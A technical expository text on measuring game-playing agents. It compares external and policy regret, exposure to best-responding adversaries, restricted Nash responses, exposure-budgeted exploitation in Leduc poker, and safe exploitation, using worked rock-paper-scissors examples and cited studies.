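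Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* that an algorithm can reduce external regret either by earning more or by steering the opponent into play against which every fixed action does badly. They write that an algorithm that does the latter is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad."

### Policy regret

Their remedy is policy regret. The evaluator chooses a set of alternative policies, called the comparator class, and works out what the agent would have earned by following each one from the start, given how the opponent would have reacted. Policy regret is the highest of those totals minus the agent's actual total.

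Arora, Dekel and Tewari mostly use constant actions as comparators, which makes CopyBot look unbeatable. The next table leaves out the opening round and luck. Its last column uses a larger class of comparators, the 27 rules that choose each move from the agent's own previous move.

| Agent's play against CopyBot | Payoff | External regret | Policy regret against constant moves | Policy regret against last-move rules |
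|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −999 | 1,998 | 0 | 1,998 |
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 | −999 | 999 |
| Cycles rock, scissors, paper | +999 | −999 | −1,998 | 0 |

Every constant move loses 999 points, so an agent that always plays rock has zero policy regret relative to constant moves. Only the last column compares each agent with the best response to the opponent. A reported policy regret is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the comparator class.

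Arora, Dekel and Tewari also consider comparators that change their action a limited number of times. Each well-chosen change turns one loss to CopyBot into a win, so ten changes would raise the best comparator's total only from −999 to −979. The cycle does much better because it changes its move every round.

SwitchBot requires yet another comparator class, made up of rules that choose each move based on the bot's last move. SwitchBot's moves don't depend on the agent's, so policy regret and external regret against constant moves are equal, and neither includes the 500 points available. A sequence of moves chosen in advance does no better on average than a constant move, because SwitchBot's choices are random.

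### How much the opponent remembers

The same 2012 paper proves that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent, even when the agent is compared only with constant actions. The proof uses an opponent whose behaviour depends permanently on the agent's first action. If the agent opens with the action it was most likely to choose, it suffers the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it suffers none.

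A rock-paper-scissors bot can't make every move lose, but a weaker version of the argument still works. Suppose the bot's designer knows the agent's opening probabilities. If the agent opens with its most likely move, the bot plays uniformly at random for the rest of the match. After any other opening, the bot always plays the move that the opening beats. A player who opens with one of those other moves and keeps playing it wins all 999 remaining rounds. The agent's most likely opening has a probability of at least a third, so its policy regret is at least about 333 points. Learning during the match can't reduce this loss, because the agent chooses its opening before it has any evidence about the bot.

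Guarantees are possible when the opponent's behaviour depends only on the agent's current action and the *m* before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari call such an opponent *m*-memory-bounded. Their method divides the match into batches of τ rounds and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to choose one action to repeat throughout each batch.

1. The agent repeats the chosen action for τ rounds.
2. After the first *m* rounds of the batch, the opponent's memory contains only that action, so it behaves as it would against a player who had always used it.
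3. The agent gives the learning algorithm the average loss over the batch, as though the batch had been a single round.

If the learning algorithm's external regret over *J* rounds is at most *R*(*J*), the policy regret of the batched version is at most

τ × *R*(*T*/τ) + *Tm*/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the middle term, which covers the rounds when the opponent is still reacting to the previous batch, but leave fewer batches to learn from. With EXP3, a relative of Hedge that needs only the payoff of the action it took, the batch length that best balances these effects gives a limit that grows with *T*^(2/3) instead of √*T*.

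This guarantee is weak in short matches. For rock-paper-scissors with *m* = 1, the main term of the limit is about 1.14 points a round over 1,000 rounds, and no agent can fall more than 2 points a round behind a comparator. Over a million rounds, the main term falls to about 0.11 points a round.

Batching can also prevent an agent from exploiting a bot. The recommended batch length for a 1,000-round match of rock-paper-scissors is between three and four rounds. With batches of four, the agent can beat CopyBot in the first round of a batch but must lose the other three, so it averages −0.5 a round at best, while a player who moves at random breaks even. The guarantee still holds because it compares the agent with constant moves, which average −1, but an agent can do well against such weak comparators and still lose heavily.

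### When the two regrets conflict

An agent with low policy regret can still have high external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves this by constructing an environment in which any sequence of play with low regret of one kind has high regret of the other. Regret counts as low here if the average per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer.

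The simplest case has two actions, 0 and 1, and the payoff depends on the last three.

- If the previous two actions were both 1, playing 1 again earns 1/2 and playing 0 earns 1.
- Otherwise the round earns nothing.

Always playing 1 earns 1/2 a round. Playing 0 earns an extra half point immediately, but the agent then earns nothing in the next two rounds, so each 0 lowers its total by at least half a point. The best policy is therefore to play 1 throughout, and an agent with low policy regret must play 1 almost all the time. External regret holds the past fixed in each round, so a comparator that plays 0 appears to earn 1 every round. An agent that always plays 1 has external regret of 1/2 a round even though its play is optimal.

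Suppose the agent has low external regret. The comparator that plays 0 scores half a point more than the agent whenever the agent plays 1 for the third time in a row, so the agent must almost never do that. It can then earn points only from the pattern 1, 1, 0, which can occur at most once every three rounds. Its average payoff is therefore at most 1/3, so its policy regret is at least 1/6 per round.

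| Sequence | Average payoff | External regret per round | Policy regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, … | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

The published proof includes the stronger claim that a player with low external regret earns almost nothing per round. The second sequence is a counterexample to that claim, but the gap between 1/3 and 1/2 is enough to prove the theorem. The first row is more worrying for an evaluator, because an agent that reaches the ceiling has large external regret.

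Arora, Dinitz and colleagues also show that the conflict disappears when both players use stable algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last few actions hardly changes what it does next. Hedge is stable because its weights move by only a few per cent each round, whereas one different move from the agent completely changes CopyBot's reply. A stable agent with low external regret against Hedge therefore also has low policy regret.

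This definition counts only the opponent's reaction to the last *m* rounds, so it leaves out anything the agent could gain by slowly steering a learning opponent over hundreds of rounds. In rock-paper-scissors, that gain is small if the opponent uses Hedge, because Hedge's regret bound limits its expected loss to 47 points over 1,000 rounds.

### Comparators that react

A constant action is a weak comparator in a game where good players respond to each other. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (Blocki, Datta and colleagues, 2013) allows comparators that react to the history of play, and varies how much the opponent reacts to them. Its motivating example is a hospital that audits a succession of temporary employees, each of whom adapts to the audits for a while and then leaves.

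*k*-adaptive regret divides the match into windows of *k* + 1 rounds. In the first round of each window, the imagined opponent repeats the move the real opponent made in that round. For the rest of the window, it reacts to the comparator as the real opponent would have. Setting *k* = 0 gives external regret, and an infinite *k* gives full adaptation.

A last-move rule that cycles correctly beats CopyBot in every round of a window except the first. In that round it faces a move CopyBot made in reply to a random player, so it averages 0. Over 1,000 rounds, a uniform random player therefore has a *k*-adaptive regret of about 500 points when *k* = 1, 750 when *k* = 3 and 900 when *k* = 9. As the window grows, the measure approaches the true shortfall of 999 but becomes harder to minimise. Blocki and colleagues show that no algorithm can minimise it in general with full adaptation.

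*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) removes the windows. Under its repeated policy regret, the comparator can be any strategy in a stated class, including one that reacts to the history and changes over time, and the opponent responds to the comparator throughout the match.

They illustrate the difference with the prisoner's dilemma, which is not a zero-sum game. Mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0. Two players who follow tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying each other's last move, get 0.6 each in every round. Each player's external regret is 0.4 a round, because defecting against a cooperator gives 1 instead of 0.6. But the opponent would respond to a real defection by defecting in the next round, so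 a player gains from defecting only in the last round. Each player's repeated policy regret is therefore at most 0.4 for the whole match.

Such a broad definition needs restrictions before any agent can achieve low regret. Liu and colleagues prove that three are necessary.

- The comparator may change its strategy only slowly. In a coin-guessing game, a comparator free to change every round could guess a whole sequence correctly, while the agent can be held to half.
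- The comparator can't have perfect recall, since it could then count the rounds and follow a prepared list of correct guesses without ever changing its strategy.
- The opponent can't have perfect recall either, for much the same reason as in the 2012 impossibility proof.

Limiting the opponent's memory to the last round or two does not satisfy the third restriction, because the opponent can store information in its own moves. For example, a bot that responds to the agent's opening and then repeats its own last move forever needs only one round of memory, but the opening affects its play permanently. Blocki and colleagues reject a sliding window of memory for the same reason.

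Liu and colleagues therefore assume that the influence of old events fades. If two histories share their last *L* rounds, the probability of any action after one must be at least 1 − γ^(*L*+1) times its probability after the other, for some constant γ below 1. With *L* = 0, this limits how strongly the opponent can react even to the previous round. CopyBot breaks the condition, since it always plays paper after rock and never after scissors. Tit-for-tat breaks it too, so the guarantees based on this condition don't cover the paper's leading example.

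One of the paper's algorithms has a guarantee under different conditions. All players, and the comparator, must base their play on a limited number of past rounds and give every action some minimum probability, and the opponent must change its strategy slowly. A version of CopyBot that moves at random in a tenth of the rounds would qualify. The ceiling against it is 0.9 a round, so there would still be plenty to exploit.

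In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) obtains a better regret rate for games with hidden information. Play takes place in episodes, such as hands of poker, and regret is measured against fixed policies that can respond to what the player sees within an episode. The result depends on several assumptions about the opponent and the game.

- The opponent's strategy in each episode comes from a fixed rule applied to the learner's last *m* policies, including the current one.
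- Small changes in the learner's policy produce only small changes in the opponent's response.
- The learner's observations eventually reveal differences in how the game works, and the learner's set of possible models includes the true one.

The algorithm keeps each policy for a long run of episodes. It discards the first *m* − 1 episodes while the opponent adjusts, and switches as soon as the data contradict the model behind the policy. Its policy regret grows as √*T* up to logarithmic factors, compared with *T*^(2/3) for the 2012 batching method. Because the reaction rule is fixed, the learner can apply what it learns about the rule to every later episode, whereas the earlier method allowed the losses to change arbitrarily.

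Arora also proves that no algorithm can improve on √*T* regret, even when the opponent has no memory and observations reveal everything about the game. The algorithm must still find the best of several options from noisy results. The upper bound is mainly of theoretical interest for now because the algorithm that achieves it has a planning step that is computationally intractable in general.

### Which regret to report

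An evaluator who knows the opponent's script doesn't need most of these restrictions, which exist because a learner has to discover the opponent's behaviour for itself. The evaluator can compute the highest expected total that any strategy could achieve against the script over the whole match, then subtract the agent's expected total to get the regret. The best responder knows the script's probabilities but doesn't know its random draws in advance. The identity at the start of this section also holds for reacting bots if the regret and the available gain are both measured using this highest expected total.

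The same calculation shows which moves were expensive. If *V*ₙ(*s*) is again the most a player can expect from state *s* with *n* rounds left, the cost of a move is

*V*ₙ(*s*) − expected value of [payoff + *V*ₙ₋₁(next state)]

Regret over a match is the sum of the expected points lost in each round relative to the best response. A uniform random player's regret grows by about 1 point per round against CopyBot and about 0.5 against SwitchBot. Against the bot that reacts permanently to the opening, an agent that opens with the wrong move incurs 999 points of regret at once and none afterwards. Its total regret is the same as the uniform player's against CopyBot, even though the agent had no chance to learn from evidence and the uniform player ignored it for 999 rounds.

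The appropriate regret depends on how the opponent behaves.

| Opponent | What to report |
|---|---|
| Fixed mixed strategy, such as the scissors-heavy bot | External regret, which agrees with the captured share apart from luck |
| Pattern in its own moves, such as SwitchBot | Regret against the best rule that reads the bot's recent moves |
| Reaction to the agent's recent moves, such as CopyBot | Policy regret against the best rule with enough memory to predict the reaction |
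| Permanent reaction to an early move | Policy regret, with the cost of the early move given separately |
| Learning algorithm, such as Hedge | External regret, and policy regret against a stated set of strategies |

If the opponent is a human, or a program that the evaluator can't inspect or rerun, the evaluator can calculate external regret from a record of the match, but not policy regret, which depends on how the opponent would have replied to moves the agent never made. If the evaluator can rerun the program from the start, they can test each alternative strategy against it in separate matches. The highest average total among those strategies, ideally confirmed on fresh matches, gives a lower bound on the ceiling and therefore on the agent's true regret.

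## How exposed the agent is while it exploits

The captured share and regret measure what an agent wins from its current opponent. They don't measure the agent's exposure, which is how much a best-responding adversary could win from it beyond the game value.

Suppose an agent facing the scissors-heavy bot plays rock with probability λ and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all three moves. On average, the random moves earn 0 against any opponent and the extra rocks earn 0.4 each against this bot, so the agent gains 0.4λ a round. An adversary who always plays paper wins λ a round from it. With λ = 0.5, the agent captures half of the available gain and has an exposure of 0.5.

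### Why the scripted opponent doesn't reveal it

The agent's payoff against the scissors-heavy bot depends only on how much more often it plays rock than paper. An agent that plays rock 25 percentage points more often than paper earns 0.1 a round, but its exposure can range from 0.125 to 0.75, depending on how often it plays scissors. The evaluator can work out the exposure from the agent's move frequencies, but not from its winnings.

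In poker, even a complete record of an agent's play may not be enough to measure its exposure. Take two agents in the second seat of Kuhn poker that bet every card after a pass. Against Folder, an opponent that never bets or calls, both win one chip a hand, the most possible. They differ only in how they respond to a bet, where one follows the equilibrium strategy and the other folds every card. Their exposures are 0.39 and 1.39 chips a hand, but no number of hands against Folder would tell them apart, because Folder never bets.

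To measure how exposed the agent is, the evaluator has to freeze it at some point in the match and compute a best response to it instead of to the opponent. This requires the agent's action probabilities at every information set, including those the scripted opponent never reaches. If the game is too large to compute an exact best response, the evaluator can train an exploiter instead, but a weak exploiter makes the agent look safer than it is.

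*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) measures exploitability because scores against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents. It adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response and divides by the number of players. In a two-player zero-sum game where the agent's strategy fills both seats, this equals the agent's average exposure over the two seats.

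An agent's loss to any one opponent is only a lower bound on its exposure, so playing against an equilibrium opponent is not enough to measure it. An equilibrium opponent fails to exploit many weaknesses. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that always plays rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy of playing uniformly at random, although its exposure is 1. Caen and colleagues test the safety of their Leduc agent against an equilibrium opponent and describe the agent as near-equilibrium. It lost 0.050 big blinds a hand more than an equilibrium player did on the same deals, but its true exposure could be much larger.

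### The exposure of a learner

A learning agent changes its strategy during the match, and an adversary who knows how it learns can steer those changes. The agent's exposure is the most that such an adversary could win over the whole match, beyond the game value of every round. The adversary may play badly for a while to draw the agent into a strategy that is easy to beat, but what it loses by doing so counts against its total.

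The next table compares this figure with the exposure of the strategy in use after 200 rounds against the scissors-heavy bot. Hedge uses the learning rate suited to a 1,000-round match.

| Agent | Exposure of the strategy in force | Exposure of the learner, per round over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 0 | 0 |
| Always rock | 1 | 1 |
| Counting agent | 1 | 1 |
| Hedge | about 0.95 | between 0.016 and 0.047 |

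The counting agent's next move is always predictable, so an adversary who predicts it wins every round, as the repeated cycle of paper, rock and scissors described earlier does. Hedge looks almost as vulnerable after 200 rounds, but the bot has lost about 55 points to Hedge by then. An adversary that used those rounds as bait could win those points back and up to 47 more, because Hedge's regret limit means it can lose at most 47 points over the whole match. The paper, rock and scissors cycle wins only about 16 points from Hedge in 1,000 rounds.

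*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that if Hedge could adjust continuously, the first term of that limit alone would cap the adversary's profit, and the adversary's best play would be one fixed mixed strategy. The paper also shows that the second term caps the extra profit available because Hedge adjusts only once a round. A higher learning rate makes the agent adapt faster but increases the second term, and at an infinite rate Hedge becomes the counting agent.

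This protection applies only to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019) shows that in some other games an adversary can keep winning more from such a learner than it could by committing to the best fixed strategy.

*Playing is believing*, by Chang and Kaelbling, gives an early demonstration of baiting. Their program plays matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the game value is 0. Its opponent learns by shifting its probabilities in small steps. The program plays a decoy policy until the opponent has adapted to it, then switches to a policy that beats the adapted opponent and wins until the opponent catches up. With full knowledge of the opponent, the program would win 1/6 of a point a round. When it had to estimate the opponent's policy and learning speed from past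 play, it won 0.08. Against a multiplicative-weights learner, a relative of Hedge, it won only about the equilibrium payoff.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026), in *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, compare baiting to a pool shark's playing badly to lure someone into a game for money. They define a "deception bonus" as how much more a player can earn from the best sequence of actions than from the best mixed strategy it could announce in advance. In a zero-sum game, the best announced strategy earns the game value, so the bonus equals the learner's exposure. An evaluator can compute it for a counting agent by working backwards from the end of the match, as for the ceiling, with the counts as the state. This works in small games, but Ahmadi and colleagues prove that even approximating the answer is NP-hard when the game can have many actions, which means an efficient general method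 is unlikely to exist.

An adversary can bait an agent at little loss to itself when a small weakness provokes a large response. The bot that plays 32.7% rock, 32.7% paper and 34.7% scissors gives up only 0.02 a round. If an agent notices the bias and always plays rock, the bot can switch to paper and win back 50 rounds of losses in one round. An agent can guard against this by limiting the exposure of every strategy it plays to at most ε. It then loses at most ε a round on average, however the adversary behaves.

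### The restricted Nash response

The extra-weight strategy gains little for its exposure. It relies on uniform play for protection, which includes paper, and paper loses to the bot's many scissors. Scissors would be better protection, since it beats the adversary's paper and breaks even against the bot. An agent that plays rock two-thirds of the time and scissors one-third gains 0.267 a round with an exposure of 1/3, while the extra-weight strategy gains only 0.133 at the same exposure.

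Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a general way to find such strategies, called the restricted Nash response.

1. Start with a model of the opponent, which gives a probability for every action at every information set.
2. Add a hidden coin toss at the start of the game. With probability *p* the opponent must follow the model for the whole hand, and otherwise it may play as it likes.
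3. Keep the result of the toss from the agent, which therefore has to use one strategy for both cases.
4. Solve this modified game for an equilibrium. The agent's half of the equilibrium is the restricted Nash response.

When the opponent is free, it plays a best response to the agent. The agent's payoff in the modified game is therefore the game value plus

*p* × gain − (1 − *p*) × exposure

where the gain is what it wins from the model beyond the game value. Setting *p* = 0 produces an equilibrium strategy, and *p* = 1 produces a best response to the model. Against the scissors-heavy bot, only one other strategy appears in between.

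| *p* | Restricted Nash response | Gain | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.56 | Uniform | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.83 | Rock 2/3, scissors 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| Above 0.83 | Always rock | 0.4 | 1 |

On a graph of gain against exposure, straight lines through these three points show the best available trade-off. Gain rises at a rate of 0.8 over the first third of a point of exposure, and at 0.2 after that. The curve flattens like this in general because an agent that accepts a little exposure uses it first where it adds the most gain.

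No strategy can lie above this curve. A strategy with a larger gain than the restricted response and no more exposure would score higher in the modified game, but the restricted response already has the highest score there. Johanson and colleagues prove this for every *p* above 0. The restricted response's exposure also can't exceed its gain × *p*/(1 − *p*), because an equilibrium strategy scores at least 0 and the restricted response must score at least as high. Milec and colleagues prove a similar bound for a version that looks only a few moves ahead. In their Leduc tests at *p* = 0.5, where the bound equals the gain, exposure rarely reached a tenth of the gain.

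A simple alternative to the restricted response is to choose at random, before each hand, whether to play the best response or an equilibrium strategy. Johanson and Bowling (2009) use this mixture as their baseline in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* and note that it trades gain for exposure only linearly. Playing the best response in half of the hands keeps half of its extra gain and generally about half of its exposure. The restricted response can instead change individual decisions, keeping the profitable deviations from equilibrium and dropping those that add a lot of exposure for little gain.

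### What restricted responses earned in poker

Johanson and colleagues tested the method in Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They modeled seven poker programs, typically from 5 million observed hands each. For each model, they computed a best response and a restricted response in a simplified version of the game. They chose *p* to keep the restricted responses' exposure in the simplified game near 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand (the small bet is the fixed bet size in the first two rounds). They then played every response against all seven programs and an equilibrium player. The table shows results for four of the seven programs, in thousandths of a small bet per hand.

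| Program modelled | Best response, against that program | Best response, average over all eight | Restricted response, against that program | Restricted response, average over all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |

The best response to A60 won a very large amount from A60 but lost so heavily to the other seven opponents that its average was negative. The restricted response won about 27% as much from A60, which was still six times what the equilibrium player won from it. Across all eight opponents, the restricted response averaged 78 and the equilibrium player 56. Against S1399, the restriction reduced winnings by almost nothing. These averages understate the danger of playing a best response, since none of the eight opponents was built to attack it. A later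 section covers exposure within a population of bots.

Lower exposure also helped against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues gave an adaptive program a choice of four restricted responses. Against two competition programs that had not been used to build those responses, it won more than the equilibrium player did. The same program did poorly against both when it had four best responses to choose from instead.

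In smaller games, Ponsen and colleagues found that values of *p* between 0.5 and 0.8 gave a noticeable gain with little exposure. In three of their four games, the trade-off changed sharply when *p* went from 0.97 to 1. An agent that aims for the whole ceiling may therefore take on most of its exposure to gain the last few per cent.

A wrong model doesn't change how exposed a strategy is, but it can eliminate the gain. Johanson and Bowling modelled a slightly over-aggressive hold'em program from different amounts of data. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising *p* made the restricted response more exposed and less profitable against the real program, until it earned less than equilibrium play. Their remedy, the data biased response, gives each information set its own *p*, which is zero where the agent has never seen the opponent act and grows with the number of observations. With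 100 or 1,000 hands, this response gained very little, but in most settings its exposure hardly rose either.

Ganzfried and Sun argue that assuming a perfect adversary is excessively conservative. If the agent is fairly confident in its model of the opponent, they would rather test the agent against strategies close to that model. For example, always playing rock still breaks even if the scissors-heavy bot moves 20 percentage points from scissors to paper. This test is useful when the opponent is a fixed program and the only doubt is how accurate the model is. It doesn't cover an opponent who deliberately misleads the agent in order to exploit its response, so an evaluator who can't rule that out needs to measure the full exposure.

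### An agent with an exposure budget

Li and Huang built an agent that checks its own exposure before it plays a strategy. It starts with equilibrium play and counts the opponent's actions in 12 groups of similar situations. It treats an action's frequency as a weakness only when the confidence interval for that frequency lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium frequency. The interval remains valid however often the agent checks it. The agent then models only as much of the deviation as the interval confirms.

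At six points in an 800-hand match, the agent solves for per-decision restricted responses at different values of *p*. It computes the exact exposure of each candidate and plays one only if its exposure is at most 0.15 chips a hand. Finding a candidate takes 6.6 seconds, and checking it takes about 3 milliseconds. The check doesn't use the model, so a bad model can make the agent miss gains but can't push its exposure above this limit.

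Li and Huang tested it in Leduc against 24 scripted opponents. Twelve had concentrated faults, playing the equilibrium except for one or two blunders such as folding the best possible hand. The other twelve had diffuse faults, with small biases at every decision and no single blunder to find. Each method played ten matches against each opponent:

- Equilibrium play ignores the opponent.
- The oracle knows the opponent's strategy and plays the exact best response.
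- The binary gate probes a suspected weakness in a tenth of hands and switches to a full best response to its model once the probes have proved profitable.
- The random mixture plays a best response to its model half of the time and the equilibrium otherwise.
- The fixed restricted response always uses *p* = 0.5.
- The budgeted method adjusts *p* and enforces the limit of 0.15.

The gains below are exact expected values in chips per hand, averaged over the last fifth of each match. The captured share is the mean gain divided by the oracle's.

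| Method | Mean gain | Captured share | Opponents exploited | Largest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 | 0 of 24 | 0 |
| Oracle | 1.169 | 1 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | 0.03 | 11 of 24 | not certified |
| Random mixture | 0.227 | 0.19 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Fixed restricted response | 0.193 | 0.17 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
| Budgeted method | 0.209 | 0.18 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |

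The random mixture won slightly more than the budgeted method but was almost 14 times as exposed. Both modelled the opponent the same way. Because the model stays close to equilibrium, many actions are worth nearly the same against it, and a best response chooses among them without regard to safety. Since the mixture plays that best response only half the time, the best response must have an exposure of at least 4.08.

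The benefit of hedging is clearest when the model of the opponent is exact. The hedged strategy mentioned earlier was a restricted response with *p* = 0.5. Against a Leduc opponent that called too often, it took 46% of the best-response gain with 6% of the best response's exposure. Randomly mixing best response and equilibrium would take about 6% of the gain at that exposure. The gains against other opponents were much smaller, and almost no gain was available within the exposure limit against a mild one.

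Li and Huang emphasise that their method earned 6.2 times as much as the binary gate, but the gate is a weak baseline because it never switched against any of the diffuse opponents. Their method gained only 8% more than the fixed restricted response. On a smaller set of six opponents, it gained 0.234 with an exposure of 0.254 under a budget of 0.30, while a fixed *p* of 0.7 gained 0.235 with an exposure of 0.248. Adjusting *p* therefore did not clearly improve the trade-off between gain and exposure, but it did enforce the exposure limit in advance. A fixed *p* stays within a budget only if the user happens to choose a suitable value.

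Equilibrium play can profit from blunders such as folding a strong hand, but Li and Huang set its value at zero "by construction". Some of the gain from the concentrated opponents may therefore have required no adaptation.

### Bait-and-punish tests

The agent's guarantee covers opponents that adapt. Li and Huang tested the agent against three such opponents, with five matches each. They also ran a version with the same detector but no budget.

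| Adversary | With the budget | Without the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plays a best response to the agent's current strategy in every hand | Lost 0.063 in its worst hand | Lost 1.79 a hand |
| Shows a strong diffuse weakness, then punishes the agent's response | Lost 0.009 a hand | Lost 1.25 a hand, and up to 3.24 in a single hand |

The third adversary played the equilibrium for 400 hands before developing a weakness. The budgeted agent was slow to detect the weakness and kept playing the equilibrium, so it neither gained nor took a risk.

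In all 12,000 hands, the agent's expected loss stayed within the exposure it had calculated, apart from a numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips. These tests mainly confirm that the program works as designed, because the guarantee already follows from the exact exposure calculation. They also never pushed the agent close to its limit of 0.15 chips a hand, since its largest exposure was 0.069. That limit is fairly generous over a full match, because an adversary could in principle win 120 chips in 800 hands.

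### More hands and a larger game

Diffuse faults take a long time to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that the agent needs around 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time instead of 10%. In 800 hands of Leduc, it gets only 40 to 155 observations in each group of situations. They therefore ran longer matches with a confidence interval better suited to large samples, and repeated the test in a version of Leduc with five ranks instead of three. The mean ceiling in the five-rank game was 0.38 chips a hand. The gains in the table are averages over the whole match.

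| Hands | Leduc: diffuse opponents confirmed | Five-rank Leduc: diffuse opponents confirmed | Five-rank Leduc: mean gain | Five-rank Leduc: captured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0.000 | 0 |
| 2,400 | 5 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| 5,000 | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The agent's exposure stayed within the budget at every match length, while its gain depended on the data. Attacking a confirmed weakness didn't always pay off. In three-rank Leduc, the agent lost about 0.002 chips a hand to two of the opponents whose weaknesses it had confirmed after 5,000 hands.

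To find out whether the larger game or the diffuse faults were to blame, Li and Huang designed twelve five-rank opponents with concentrated faults and set the screening rules in advance. A best response would have won 1.30 to 1.39 chips a hand from each of the three opponents that passed, but the budgeted method, the random mixture and the fixed restricted response all captured nothing in 800 hands.

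This result is less surprising than it looks because the screening rules kept only opponents whose fault arose in a situation so rare that short samples usually contained no example of it. Eight of the nine rejected candidates failed because the agent would have seen the relevant situation too often. The test therefore shows that an agent can miss a large weakness that rarely comes up, but not how well the method handles concentrated faults in larger games generally.

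### Reading a low share under a strict budget

In the main Leduc test, the budgeted method captured 18% of the available gain. The ceiling in that calculation is the gain of a player who knows the opponent perfectly and accepts any exposure, whereas the agent has to learn about the opponent and stay within its budget. The random mixture's result gives a rough estimate of how much each requirement reduces the gain. Half of the mixture's play is equilibrium play, which counts as 0, so the best response to its model of the opponent must earn about 2 × 0.227 = 0.454. That is 39% of the ceiling, and roughly what this way of learning would capture late in the match with no limit on exposure. The budget then reduces 0.454 to 0.209, so learning and the budget each remove more than half of what the agent could otherwise have won.

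Most of the learning loss occurs against the diffuse opponents. The fixed restricted response gained an average of 0.370 against the concentrated opponents and 0.017 against the diffuse ones, and it exploited only two of the diffuse opponents. A mean share across all opponents therefore describes neither group well.

A better ceiling for a budgeted agent is the most that any strategy within the budget could win from the same opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an exposure limit of 0.15 allows a gain of at most 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12 from the scissors-heavy bot. An agent that earns 0.12 has captured 30% of the available gain, which is all its budget permits. To find this ceiling in poker, an evaluator can compute restricted responses to the opponent's true strategy, raising *p* until the exposure reaches the limit. Guo's experiments with hidden cards used this kind of ceiling, which is why a learner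 with a safety limit could score 98% in them.

An agent can also capture a large share under a strict exposure limit. Li and Huang repeated their test in a small version of Liar's Dice, a bidding game with hidden dice, and lowered the limit to 0.05. Both dice become visible at the end of every hand, so the agent learns faster than in poker. Against the opponents whose faults it confirmed, it captured between 67% and 100% of the oracle's gain, and its exposure never rose above 0.003.

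## What can be captured without risking the game value

An exposure limit caps what an adversary can win from the agent in each hand, but small losses can still add up over a match. A stricter rule requires the agent's expected total to be at least the game value of all the rounds played, whatever the opponent does. Exploiting an opponent under this rule is called safe exploitation. Equilibrium play always satisfies the rule, so the question is how much more an agent can win without breaking it.

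### A small allowance for losses

McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, came close to this standard with an algorithm called Safe Policy Selection. The agent keeps a running budget. In each round it plays the strategy that its model of the opponent rates highest, among those whose exposure is within the budget. It then updates the budget:

new budget = old budget + allowance + (expected payoff of the agent's strategy against the opponent's actual move − game value)

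In rock-paper-scissors, the allowance is 1 point in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. These allowances add up to about 7.5 points over 1,000 rounds, which is the most the agent can lose on average. The total grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, so the loss per round shrinks towards zero as the match gets longer.

McCracken and Bowling took 24 programs from the first rock-paper-scissors competition and used each as the opponent model in their algorithm. They ran 50 tournaments for each version, with 1,000-round matches against every other entrant. For comparison, they let Hedge choose between each program's move and a random one. The table shows the average total score per tournament for four of the programs.

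| Program | On its own | With Safe Policy Selection | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| ZQ Bot | −260 | 1,742 | 1,127 |
| Peterbot | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

Safe Policy Selection significantly improved 15 of the 24 scores and significantly reduced none. Iocaine Powder, the strongest program, kept 99.8% of its winnings. Hedge significantly lowered the scores of five of the stronger programs. In matches that a program had been losing, Safe Policy Selection raised the average result to −3.7 points. In matches that a program had been winning, it lowered the result by an average of 4.5 points. In one of two large exceptions, Knucklehead's winnings from Peterbot fell from 803 points to 279. McCracken and Bowling attribute this drop to small changes in play that triggered a different style in the opponent.

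### Why lucky winnings don't count

The allowance means the agent can still finish slightly below the game value. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2011), in *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games*, argue that an agent can't avoid this by risking only what it has already won. They describe a player who is $50 ahead after 50 rounds and then risks up to $1 a round for the next 50. The opponent may have been playing an equilibrium strategy all along, in which case the lead was luck.

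Rock-paper-scissors shows where the loss comes from. Suppose an agent plays uniformly at random for 50 rounds and then, if it is ahead, plays rock until the lead is gone. Its score after 50 rounds averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. An adversary who always plays paper from then on wins back every lead, but the agent never recovers its deficits. The lead averages 2.3 points across all matches, counting matches without a lead as zero, so the agent loses an average of 2.3 points a match.

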